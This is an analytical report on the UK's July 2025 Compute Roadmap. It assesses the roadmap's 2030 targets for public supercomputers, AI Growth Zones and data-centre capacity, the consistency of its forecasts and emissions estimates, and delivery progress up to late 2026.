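# The UK Compute Roadmap of July 2025 and its targets for 2030

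## What the roadmap promises and how each promise can be checked

The UK Compute Roadmap is the British government's plan for the country's computing power up to 2030. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 17 July 2025, with an evidence annex that contains the forecasts. The plan covers the public supercomputers that researchers use, which the state can buy itself, and the far larger stock of commercial data centres, which private companies build and ministers can only encourage.

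### The basic terms

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) uses "compute" to mean processing power, which is supplied by chips in data centres and usually used remotely. AI needs compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, often on thousands of tightly linked chips. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and DSIT expects it to make up most of the demand. Training can be done almost anywhere, while inference may benefit from being near its users.

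DSIT measures the capacity of the public AI machines in AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, and the public service had 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025. AI work tolerates rough numbers, so manufacturers quote its speeds at low precision, which makes them far higher than the speeds used to rank scientific supercomputers. Nearly all of the 21 comes from Isambard-AI in Bristol. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* reports that this machine reaches over 21 exaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, and over 250 petaFLOPS, about a quarter of one exaFLOPS, with the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulation needs.

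Commercial data centres are usually measured by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because power limits how much equipment a building can run. IT load is the power the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overheads. Isambard-AI occupies a 5 MW facility, so a gigawatt would supply about 200 such facilities. The UK has roughly 2 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026).

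### How the plan came about

The roadmap has a long and rather contentious history. In March 2023 an expert panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice-president, reported in the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) that the UK had 1.3% of global compute capacity and no machine in the world's top 25. The panel asked for a ten-year vision in 2023, a detailed roadmap by spring 2024 and a full exascale machine (at least one exaFLOPS, on the scientific measure) by 2026. Conservative ministers responded by pledging about £900 million in the March 2023 Budget, according to *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*, published by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. The machine was to be installed in Edinburgh.

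Labour won the election of July 2024 and shelved the project within weeks. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, the money consisted of £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the public AI service that now consists of Isambard-AI and a Cambridge machine called Dawn. The university had already spent £31 million on housing for its computer. DSIT said the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). A useful test of Kyle's own roadmap is therefore whether anyone has allocated the money for it.

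The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Labour had commissioned from the government adviser Matt Clifford, came out in January 2025. Its first recommendation was that the government produce, within six months, a long-term plan for AI infrastructure "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". Ministers agreed in the formal government response, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They also accepted a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR by 2030 and said the government would "publish the Compute Strategy in Spring 2025".

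The roadmap was not published in spring, and techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) shows that the industry was still waiting for it in mid-May. Funding came before the roadmap. At the June Spending Review, the Chancellor confirmed up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer, on top of £1 billion that the Prime Minister had just announced for the AIRR. The Edinburgh decision was a reversal, as Villegas (2025) reported in *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project*. In the UK government's press release, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, ministers no longer described the machine as exascale and said they expected to publish the roadmap "this summer".

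DSIT published the roadmap four days after Clifford's six-month deadline. That delay matters much less than the roadmap's shorter horizon. In January DSIT committed to a ten-year roadmap, but the published version sets out funding and dates only up to 2030, after which DSIT intends to renew commitments at the next Spending Review.

### Ten actions, five checkable commitments

The roadmap contains ten actions. The first three commit the government to spending up to £2 billion on public machines, setting up National Supercomputing Centres, and sharing access with other countries. The centres, the first of which is in Edinburgh, are hubs that run major machines and also supply data, software, training and user support. The next two actions cover who gets to use the machines. They steer capacity towards national priorities and guarantee time for the AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced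 models for risks, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Actions six to eight cover AI Growth Zones, their energy supply and their local benefits. The zones are sites where the government helps developers of large data centres with power and planning. The last two actions aim to help British firms develop new computing technology.

DSIT worded much of the roadmap so loosely that failure would be hard to detect. For example, it could meet its promise to "explore new models for delivering the energy infrastructure" with very little work. Five commitments are firmer.

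| The number | The date | Who pays | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR grows from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS | By 2030 | Taxpayers, over £1 billion, possibly with private partners | Funded commitment |
| One national supercomputer in Edinburgh, for up to £750 million | Online in 2027 | Taxpayers | Funded commitment |
| A core group of growth zones of at least 500 MW each, at least one of them above 1 GW | By 2030 | Mostly private developers | Goal |
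| At least 6 GW of AI-capable data-centre capacity | By 2030 | Nobody named; in practice mostly private companies | Forecast of need |
| One full refresh of the roadmap | 2030 | Government | Commitment with no budget of its own |

The public money listed on the roadmap's closing "at a glance" page adds up to about £1.75 billion, compared with a headline figure of "up to £2 billion". DSIT allots up to £750 million to Edinburgh and about £250 million to the AIRR in a phase that starts in 2025, then about £750 million more to the AIRR in a phase that starts in 2027.

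The other £250 million will probably go on software, skills, data and further supercomputing centres, since DSIT allocates up to £1 billion in the second phase to AIRR expansion and "ecosystem building". The first phase also has ecosystem building in its heading, but its two hardware items use up the whole £1 billion. If the rounded figures can be taken at face value, almost all the money for people and software comes in 2027 or later, although DSIT planned to launch a software challenge and a skills programme in 2026. The government could also spend well under £2 billion without breaking its promise about the total, because the commitment is for "up to" that amount.

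### What would count as keeping them

The AIRR target could be checked against a list of the machines open to users in 2030, with speeds at a stated precision that add up to 420 AI exaflops. The weakness in this check is that DSIT didn't specify the precision in the box explaining the unit. The 2025 baseline uses 8-bit numbers. Newer AI chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the headline speed of the same hardware, so the government could reach 420 with about half the hardware a reader in 2025 would have expected.

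DSIT intends to get some of the expansion from cloud companies and some from partnerships with private firms. It wants this capacity to be in the UK, but it gives no rule for counting rented chips or a share in someone else's supercomputer. The deadline could also be later than "by 2030" suggests, because the January response's timetable for the twentyfold expansion runs to the financial year 2030/31, which ends in March 2031.

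The promise of a supercomputer in Edinburgh is easier to check, since the machine will either be running researchers' jobs or not. However, DSIT gave the date as "2027" in the main text and "early 2027" on the summary page, and "online" could mean the first cabinets switched on or a full service. DSIT also projected a capacity that would put the machine among "the top 5 supercomputers of today". The fair test of that is the mid-2025 ranking, and a published benchmark score would settle it. A weaker machine would not clearly break a promise, because in June ministers had made the system's size subject to value for money.

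DSIT wants growth-zone sites "capable of serving at least 500MW of demand by 2030", so the test depends on how "capable" is read. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, used nearly the same wording in October 2025, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said sites must be able to deliver at least 500 MW of power for AI by 2030 and offer at least 100 acres for development by 2028. A field with a large enough grid connection would pass on a generous reading, but a strict reading requires chips drawing 500 MW. Press reports that each zone would "offer" 500 MW obscured this difference. Metered IT load at each named site would be the best evidence, and energised grid connections would be much weaker evidence.

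DSIT also never said how many sites make up a "core group". For the first zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, the January response gives a starting capacity of 100 MW and "plans to scale up to 500MW", but no date for the larger figure.

Very little of the money for these sites is public. In DSIT's follow-up paper that November, *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), the government promised to give zones priority for grid connections and cut their electricity bills. It offered £4.5 million for planning experts and up to £5 million per zone for local schemes, and hoped to attract up to £100 billion of private investment. An auditor could hold ministers quite strictly to the grid and planning measures, but construction depends on investors.

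Anyone will be able to check in 2030 whether a refreshed roadmap exists. It will be harder to check whether its evaluation is honest, because DSIT named no independent evaluator. The next general election must be held by August 2029, so the ministers who evaluate the results may well not be the ones who set the targets.

### The 6 GW figure is a forecast

The roadmap's best-known number is a forecast that is often described as a target. DSIT wrote that by 2030 the country "will need at least 6GW" of AI-capable capacity. RCR Wireless called this a target in its headline, *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) did the same within the month, and warned that Britain was unlikely to meet the target at the current pace of construction. In April 2026, Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) called it "DSIT's 2030 target"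 and described it as out of reach. Parliament's own researchers have stayed closer to the original. Clark and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the UK "will need around 6 GW", though their summary omits "at least" and "AI-capable".

How to judge the 6 GW figure depends on whether it was a target or a forecast of need. If the country has 4 GW in 2030 and 6 GW was a target, the government missed it by a third. If 6 GW was a forecast, the next step is to find out whether customers went short, by checking whether prices rose and whether firms queued for capacity or sent their work abroad. If data centres were half empty at 4 GW, DSIT had overestimated demand, and building the other 2 GW would have been a waste. If the country reached 6 GW but demand rose to 9 GW, it would have hit the "target" and still be short. DSIT warned that demand could exceed the baseline significantly.

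DSIT is partly to blame for the confusion between its 6 GW forecast and its goals for the growth zones. It placed the forecast directly above the goals, under an action that begins "Deliver large scale AI Infrastructure", so a reader could take the whole passage as one pledge. But the goals don't add up to the forecast. The government had designated five zones by November 2026. Four at the 500 MW minimum and one at 1 GW would provide 3 GW, half of the stated need, with the rest left to sites outside the programme or not assigned to anyone. In its November 2025 paper, DSIT also accepted that certain AI workloads "can and will be serviced offshore", which would be an odd concession if the 6 GW were a binding domestic target. When ministers summarised the roadmap for the Commons, in the UK Parliament's *Publication of the UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), they left out the 6 GW figure.

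It is fairer to judge the government on whether it delivers the zones and removes the obstacles it promised to remove, and to test the 6 GW figure as a prediction.

DSIT described 6 GW of AI-capable capacity as a threefold increase on the capacity available today, but today's 2 GW includes data centres of every kind, and DSIT says most existing facilities suit general business computing rather than AI. The press version, in which Britain would triple its *AI-capable* capacity, therefore understates the increase required. It is hard to say by how much, because the roadmap has no measurable threshold for "AI-capable".

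### First reactions, and who answers for the plan now

The technology industry's trade body, techUK (2025), responded the next day. It welcomed the roadmap as "a crucial step" and liked the timelines and the funding behind them, but complained of "inconsistent compute policy over the last 12 months", citing the halted Edinburgh machine. In its view, the stop and restart had made a real problem worse, because most public systems were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Its other main objection was the lack of detail on delivery, which it called "surprising, since the role of a roadmap needs to be clarifying delivery". It found no plan for securing a reliable supply of chips, although it had hoped in May that the strategy would include one, and little on whether the state would help researchers and businesses pay for commercial cloud services.

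techUK's members sell much of what the roadmap would buy, and its technology director sat on the 2023 review panel, so its enthusiasm for spending is no surprise. The complaint about consistency is harder to discount. A company deciding whether to bid for a five-year programme has good reason to care that ministers cancelled the last one after less than a year.

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, has since broken up DSIT. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) under Jonathan Reynolds, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's official account, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention compute. The Institute for Government,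 a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would create uncertainty and "a loss of focus".

In practice, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) seems to have taken over most of the responsibility for the roadmap. It published the *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) in October, but on the same day the Treasury issued separate voluntary standards for developers, *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). Narayan, now minister for AI, sits in both BIST and the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. He is probably the person to ask first about the roadmap as a whole, though more senior colleagues are responsible for the money for the public machines and the policy for private ones.

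## Checking the forecasts behind the numbers

DSIT bases its case for the 6 GW target and the twentyfold AIRR expansion on the roadmap's evidence annex, whose supply and demand figures come from the consultancy McKinsey. DSIT (2025) warned that the figures are preliminary and that the analysis "does not represent an agreed government forecast". Outsiders can't rerun the model, because most of its footnotes cite internal McKinsey analysis and expert interviews, but they can check the published numbers against each other, and quite a few are inconsistent.

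### How McKinsey arrived at a compute gap

The compute gap is forecast demand for data-centre capacity minus forecast supply, in gigawatts of IT load.

For supply, McKinsey started with the 1.8 GW in about 330 British data centres in 2024. It used a commercial database to add the expansions and new sites that companies had announced. To cover unannounced projects, it estimated what the five largest cloud companies ("hyperscalers") would spend worldwide, took the UK's share and converted the money into gigawatts. That share has been about 9%, and McKinsey expected it to fall to 5% by 2030, possibly because of costly power, slow delivery and scarce land. It then allowed for the queue for grid connections and for announced projects that never happen.

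McKinsey estimated demand separately for each type of computing and added the results. For business use, it estimated how much AI could automate in each industry and how quickly firms would adopt it, converted that into spending, and divided by the running cost per watt to get power. It treated public services, healthcare and defence in much the same way. For consumer use, it multiplied the number of daily exchanges a person has with a chatbot by the computing each exchange needs. For training, it took the known costs of companies such as OpenAI, extended the past growth, and converted the result into power. It based its estimate for traditional computing, such as databases and websites, on worldwide shipments of ordinary processors.

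The conversion from money to power is somewhat suspect, and an error in it would carry through to the gigawatt figures. DSIT didn't publish the rate McKinsey used for demand. The only worked example in the annex puts the cost of training GPT-4 in Britain at about £9.5 billion, almost all of it for running a 1 GW data centre for a year. But elsewhere the same document gives the power needed to train GPT-4 as 10 to 100 MW.

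For 2030, McKinsey's demand scenarios run from 5.1 to 8.5 GW, with a central case of 6.3 GW. It expected supply of 3.3 GW, which leaves a gap of 3 GW. The "up to 5GW" in DSIT's headline comes from setting the same supply against the highest demand. DSIT also charted a "medium" supply scenario, and the bars for 2030 add up to 5.3 GW. The gap looks very different with that figure:

| Demand in 2030 | With 3.3 GW of supply | With 5.3 GW of supply |
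|---|---|---|
| Low: 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW short | 0.2 GW spare |
| Medium: 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW short | 1.0 GW short |
| High: 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW short | 3.2 GW short |

DSIT called the 3.3 GW the "base" case and didn't say how it relates to the low, medium and high supply scenarios. It is probably the low one. Growth from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 3.3 GW in 2030 is about 10.6% a year, and five more years at that rate gives 5.5 GW, close to the low scenario's 5.4 GW for 2035. Planning and connection delays persist in the low scenario, while the connection delays are gone in the medium one.

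If that reading is right, fixing the grid queue would remove about 2 GW of the 3 GW central gap, even if British electricity stayed expensive and planning stayed complex. This strengthens the case for the roadmap's grid reforms but weakens DSIT's claim that a significant gap remains "despite efforts to increase supply". By 2035 the high supply scenario reaches 11 GW, 1.4 GW more than medium demand.

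The forecast's starting point is also doubtful. McKinsey put 2024 demand at 1.8 GW, exactly equal to supply, which would mean every data centre was full. Clark and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 2.5% of UK electricity. Average national demand is about 37 GW, so data centres draw roughly 0.9 GW, including cooling, compared with about 2 GW of capacity. Alexander (2026) mapped the sector in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and also found that much of today's capacity is unused. Operators need some headroom, and old buildings often can't hold AI chips, so the unused capacity wouldn't absorb all the growth. But a forecast that starts from capacity will tend to overstate actual use.

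British firms could fill most of a 3 GW gap by renting computers in countries such as Norway or Spain, which might be a loss to the economy but wouldn't leave them short of computing power. McKinsey counted work that could run abroad as well as work that must stay in Britain, and DSIT accepted that current supply meets "sovereign" demand, the part that must stay.

Oxford Economics forecasts that UK data centres will use 26.2 terawatt hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, according to Intelligent CXO's *UK can only win global AI race with rapid nuclear rollout*. At 90% of capacity, McKinsey's supply figure of 3.3 GW equates to about 26 TWh a year, and its demand figure of 6.3 GW to about 50 TWh. The Oxford Economics forecast is therefore much closer to McKinsey's supply figure, even though it was made for the Nuclear Industry Association, which has an interest in high electricity demand.

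### The 6 GW includes computing that isn't AI

The roadmap's "at least 6GW" clearly comes from McKinsey's central case of 6.3 GW. However, McKinsey's figure covers all computing, while the roadmap's covers only AI-capable capacity.

DSIT didn't give AI's share of 2030 demand in gigawatts, but it can be estimated from the department's growth rates. In DSIT's forecast, traditional demand grows by 6% a year to reach 2.4 GW in 2035. Working backwards gives about 1.8 GW in 2030, which leaves about 4.5 GW of the total for AI. By the same calculation, AI demand in the central case wouldn't reach 6 GW until about 2032. In 2030 it would be about 3.3 GW in the low scenario and 6.7 GW in the high one.

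The figure makes more sense as 6 GW of data-centre capacity of every kind, though DSIT has a partial defence. McKinsey left out any large growth in training frontier models in Britain, which would add to its forecast. Developers may also build most new sites to AI standards, whatever they are used for.

If the roadmap's "threefold increase" refers only to AI capacity, it would be twelvefold, since DSIT's supply chart shows only 0.5 GW of AI capacity in 2025. The same chart shows 3.2 GW in 2030, assuming the grid delays are over.

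### The twentyfold target rests on hospitals

Ministers accepted the twentyfold target six months before DSIT published the analysis that supposedly supports it, so the target may have come before the analysis. In the annex, DSIT wrote that a surge in public-sector demand "underpins" the target. That demand could reach 0.2 GW by 2030, mainly from running AI models in healthcare, and DSIT treated this as equivalent to another 420 exaFLOPS.

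A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs computing at every hour of the day, under strict rules on patient data, whereas the AIRR gives researchers and companies time for particular projects. A forecast of NHS inference is therefore poor evidence of how much time academics and start-ups will want. The 350% oversubscription of UK Research and Innovation's AI cluster in a year, also cited in the annex, is better evidence. It supports expanding the AIRR several times over, but a twentyfold expansion can't be justified without a forecast of growth in research use. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government's later evaluation found the AIRR's early capacity sufficient, but demand has since begun to strain it.

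The arithmetic is also inconsistent. The roadmap gives 420 exaFLOPS as the AIRR's total capacity in 2030, while the annex gives 420 as an addition, a difference of only about 5%. The public-sector demand figures are a bigger problem. DSIT described demand as rising 22-fold between 2024 and 2030 in the high scenario, but from 0.1 to 0.2 GW in the medium one. The choice of scenario can't explain this gap, because both scenarios should start from the same current level of demand.

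One possible explanation is that DSIT used the capacity of the state's two AI machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, as its measure of public-sector demand. Their combined capacity is roughly 20 exaFLOPS, and adding 420 to a starting point of 20 gives exactly a 22-fold rise. The 0.1 GW may also include ordinary government computing.

DSIT's forecast for 2030 also fails to account for improvements in chip efficiency after 2025. It equated 6.1 GW of private demand with 12,000 exaFLOPS and 0.2 GW of public demand with 420, which is roughly 2,000 exaFLOPS per gigawatt in both cases. Isambard-AI and Dawn are already at least as efficient, delivering about 21 exaFLOPS from less than 0.01 GW.

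Yet DSIT also reported that the performance of AI chips improves by 31% a year. If chips achieved this without drawing more power, they would perform nearly four times as well after five years. The 0.2 GW would then supply about 1,600 exaFLOPS, or 420 exaFLOPS would need only about 50 MW. The real gain per watt will probably be smaller, since newer chips tend to draw more power. McKinsey estimated public demand as spending and then as power, so the power figure is more basic than the exaFLOPS figure. If the power figure is right, 420 exaFLOPS would fall well short of the demand DSIT used to justify it.

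### The emissions error

In the original annex of July 2025, DSIT (2025) estimated that greenhouse gas emissions from AI computing in the UK could be 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 by 2035. By its estimate, this is under 0.05% of projected national emissions, or as much as 5,000 to 23,600 households emit in a year.

The climate news site Carbon Brief showed in March 2026 that DSIT's maximum of 0.142 MtCO2 a year couldn't be right. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher*, took DSIT's own high-demand figure of 11.2 GW for AI and assumed that the data centres would run at 90% of capacity, which comes to about 88 TWh a year. To stay within DSIT's maximum, that electricity would have to emit less than 2 grams of CO2 per kilowatt hour. The government's goal for the grid in 2030 is 50 grams, and DSIT's figure was supposed to represent a pessimistic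 case. At 50 grams, the same data centres would emit about 4.4 MtCO2 a year, some thirty times DSIT's maximum.

The 90% is perhaps too high, given how much capacity seems to be idle now. But halving it only raises the implied figure to about 3 grams, so the objection still holds. Gabbatiss also calculated that emissions would be around 2 MtCO2 a year if gas supplied 5% of the electricity, and over 30 MtCO2 if the data centres relied heavily on gas.

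After Carbon Brief got in touch, DSIT deleted its estimate. On 20 April 2026 it published a new one of 34 to 123 MtCO2 over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's total. *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026) sets the 123 MtCO2 beside the old figure of 0.142 MtCO2, although the new figure covers a decade and the old one a single year. The new figure is nearly 900 times the old one. Averaged over ten years, it is about 12 MtCO2 a year, or nearly 90 times the old figure, which is roughly the comparison in Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026). This is still approximate because DSIT expects emissions to be falling by 2035, so an average year isn't the same as the final one.

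The most likely cause is a unit error. DSIT's 2025 chart has an axis labelled "Thousands CO2" that runs up to 160,000, and its title gives the period as 2025 to 2035. A bar at 142,000 would be 0.142 MtCO2 if the unit was tonnes, but 142 MtCO2 if it was thousands of tonnes. If it was thousands, the original range was 25 to 142 MtCO2 over the decade, close to the new range of 34 to 123. In that case, the new modelling hardly changed the estimate, and DSIT had understated its own results by a factor of a thousand.

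DSIT gave a blander explanation in the list of changes in its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), saying it had updated the content "to reflect new analysis" and that it routinely reviews such work. Routine updates don't usually move an estimate this far. DSIT also changed its account of who did the work. The first version said that DSIT had commissioned Cambridge Econometrics to assess the environmental impacts. The second said that someone on secondment from the firm had worked within DSIT's team and that DSIT was responsible for the results.

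The corrected range passes a rough version of Carbon Brief's test. If AI demand grows steadily between the published figures for 2024, 2030 and 2035, the new totals imply emissions of about 120 to 220 grams per kilowatt hour. That is believable for a grid that still burns some gas, especially since DSIT also counted emissions from building data centres and hardware. The lower end depends on the government meeting its clean-power plans.

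### The water figure is still wrong

DSIT replaced its water estimate at the same time, and the new estimate contains the same kind of error. DSIT now projects that AI computing in the UK will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water a year in 2035. Water companies in England supply about 14 billion litres a day, or roughly 5 billion cubic metres a year. DSIT's projection is 20 to 100 times that amount.

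The figure of half a trillion cubic metres of water also fails on physical grounds. Spread over 88 TWh, it comes to more than 5,000 litres per kilowatt hour. DSIT attributes most of the water to cooling, but a kilowatt hour of heat can evaporate only about 1.5 litres.

The chart beside this text shows cumulative use in millions of cubic metres, while the text gives annual use in trillions. "Trillion" should probably read "billion". The range would then be 100 to 500 million cubic metres a year, or about 1 to 6 litres per kilowatt hour in the high-demand case. The lower part of that range is plausible.

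Somebody should have noticed the problem in the 2025 version, where DSIT put the UK's cumulative water use at 1.1 to 1.9 trillion cubic metres by 2035, directly after a forecast that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027.

### A newer study doesn't settle demand

In November 2026, BIST published *Quantifying artificial intelligence (AI) compute user demand*, a study by the consultancy Technopolis. According to the questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, DSIT had commissioned the study to estimate demand up to 2035. It could have been a useful check on McKinsey's forecast, since it draws on a survey of people who use AI compute.

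Salmon reports its main result in H100-hours, the hours of work done by one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Technopolis estimated current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031.

A chip running continuously provides 8,760 hours of computing a year, so meeting current demand would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s. At the H100's rated 700 watts, the chips alone would draw 2.6 to 3.2 GW. Estimates of the UK's total data-centre capacity range from about 1.6 GW, in Computer Weekly, to 2.4 GW, in Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid*. The reported demand would therefore exceed the UK's capacity even if every data centre contained only H100s. AI's actual share is much smaller. DSIT put it at a third of demand in 2024, and an executive at the computer maker HPE, quoted in City AM's *Britain's data centres are eating the grid*, put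 it at 15% of data-centre energy use.

The forecast for 2031 is even stranger, because it implies about 126 million H100s drawing 88 GW, nearly twice the national peak of 45 GW in February 2026. Chips in 2031 will do more per watt, but even the fourfold gain considered earlier would leave demand at about 22 GW. McKinsey's central case for AI in 2030 is about 4.5 GW. If each chip needs a kilowatt, as DSIT assumed, that is roughly 39 billion H100-hours a year, about the same as Technopolis's estimate for today.

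Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand. That share would be at least 5 billion H100-hours a year, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply less than 0.1 billion. Technopolis may have counted work that British users send abroad, or work they would do if they had the chips, but neither would explain the 15%. The figure probably describes a share of users or survey answers rather than hours. Salmon notes that the survey probably over-represents people who already use national facilities, which would push that share up.

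Correcting for a thousandfold error, like the one that probably distorted the emissions estimate, wouldn't make the figures plausible either. Demand would then be 33 to 40 million hours, which would occupy fewer than 5,000 chips, and Isambard-AI alone has more than that. The predicted growth, about thirtyfold in five years, is easier to believe than the starting level, because much of it could come from faster chips instead of more power. Until BIST reconciles the hours with the country's installed capacity, the study can't confirm or replace McKinsey's forecast.

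## Judging delivery of the public supercomputers

Ministers committed over £1 billion to the twentyfold AIRR expansion, so they have fewer excuses for missing that target than any other in the roadmap, even though the forecast behind it may be weak. By early December 2026, the government had made little progress. It had opened one fairly small extra machine, signed one set of chip contracts and announced a very large supercomputer for the end of the decade.

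### Buying the capacity

DSIT planned to buy dedicated supercomputers for training and other jobs that need tightly linked chips, and to rent cloud services for inference and sudden peaks in demand. It also planned to look for private partners to design, build and perhaps run some of the machines. Annual spending would rise to more than £300 million in 2029, so most of the capacity was due to arrive late in the decade.

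The AIRR's two machines didn't grow in the nine months after the roadmap was published. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips, the same as in July 2025.

The first addition came in Cambridge. The government announced £36 million in January 2026 to make the university's supercomputing centre six times as powerful with AMD's MI355X chips, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The new machine, Zenith, launched quickly, in June, but it's much smaller than Isambard-AI. Capacity reports that Zenith's two systems came 67th and 68th in that month's Top500, the world ranking of scientific supercomputers, while Isambard-AI had been 11th the previous November. The University of Cambridge describes Zenith as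 a shared machine for simulation and AI, so the AIRR may get only part of its time.

Progress on cloud capacity has been slower. DSIT promised in the roadmap to start buying it, but a year later its *Expression of Interest* (2026) still described "AIRR Cloud" as a future service.

The private partnerships have produced even less. DSIT wants the host of its next big machine to be led by a research organisation that has run national computing services and can receive money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. A company could join such a bid but probably couldn't lead it. This requirement keeps the machine under public control, which is a reasonable aim, but gives up some of the speed that DSIT hoped to get from private builders.

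### The £750 million machine

On 8 June 2026 ministers announced a plan worth £1.1 billion to back British chip firms and expand public computing. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) treats the package as a strategy for "sovereign compute", meaning computing power that Britain controls or can rely on. The biggest item in DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) is £750 million for an AIRR supercomputer that mixes several types of chip. The rest includes up to £150 million for an investment fund, £120 million for chip development and £80 million for skills.

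The £750 million that ministers presented as new was probably already in the roadmap, which had set aside about that much for the AIRR in the phase starting in 2027. DSIT also said the machine would "continue the AIRR expansion programme". The change is that DSIT reserved £400 million of the money for specialised chips, mostly for inference, to give British designers a customer. If this is the roadmap's money, only a little over £200 million of the original £1 billion remains for cloud services and anything else after Zenith is paid for.

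Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) gives 2030 as the supercomputer's deployment date. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* objects that commercial systems could overtake its specifications by then. The schedule DSIT published the following month offers a decent answer, because buying in stages lets the department wait before choosing the later chips. A first phase, using up to 10 MW, should go live in early 2028, and the full service, using 20 to 30 MW, in the financial year 2029/30.

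Finding a site is the more urgent problem. DSIT gave potential hosts until 10 August 2026 to express interest. A formal selection might follow, but DSIT committed no money to any host. Even a host chosen on that date would have had about 18 months to get 10 MW of power and cooling ready.

The chips are already late. DSIT meant to award the first £150 million in the summer, but the contracts didn't come out until 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) lists three British winners, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, which share £146.8 million. The money comes through an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that isn't yet on the market. The products must meet technical specifications agreed beforehand, according to the UK government's *A decisive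 shift to power British AI*. That should stop taxpayers paying for chips that don't work, but it won't fill the gap in the AIRR if the chips fail.

### The running total

Only the two original machines have a stated capacity in AI exaFLOPS, so Zenith's has to be estimated. Dawn accounts for less than 1 of the 21 AI exaFLOPS, so if "six times as powerful" refers to the same measure, Zenith adds at most 5.

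| Capacity | Date | Cost | AI exaFLOPS | Running total in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI and Dawn | July 2025 | About £250 million | 21 | 21 |
| Zenith | June 2026 | £36 million | Not stated; perhaps up to 5 | Up to about 26 |
| AIRR Cloud | Still to come in July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | No change |
| Chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | Contracts December 2026; service due early 2028 | £146.8 million | Not stated | No change |
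| Rest of the £750 million machine | 2028 to 2030 | About £600 million | Not stated | No change |

The AIRR had about 5% of its target capacity, or 6% with a generous allowance for Zenith. Sunrise, a 6.76-exaFLOPS machine for fusion research, shouldn't count towards the total because DSIT doesn't list it as part of the AIRR and the energy department paid for it, as Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* reports.

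Going from 21 to 420 takes another 399 exaFLOPS, which is 19 more Isambard-AIs. Dividing 21 exaFLOPS by 5,448 chips gives about 3.9 petaFLOPS per chip with 8-bit numbers (a petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS). The count depends heavily on the precision DSIT uses for the new machines:

| Precision | Speed of one chip | Chips needed for 399 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.9 petaFLOPS | 207,000 |
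| 8-bit | 3.9 petaFLOPS | 103,500 |
| 4-bit | 7.7 petaFLOPS | 52,000 |

The last row is hypothetical, because Isambard-AI's chips have no fast 4-bit mode. Newer chips are faster even at the same precision. AMD advertises about 10 petaFLOPS at 8 bits for the MI355X, the chip in Zenith, so about 40,000 would be enough. All these figures are peak speeds that assume the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, and real work runs a good deal slower.

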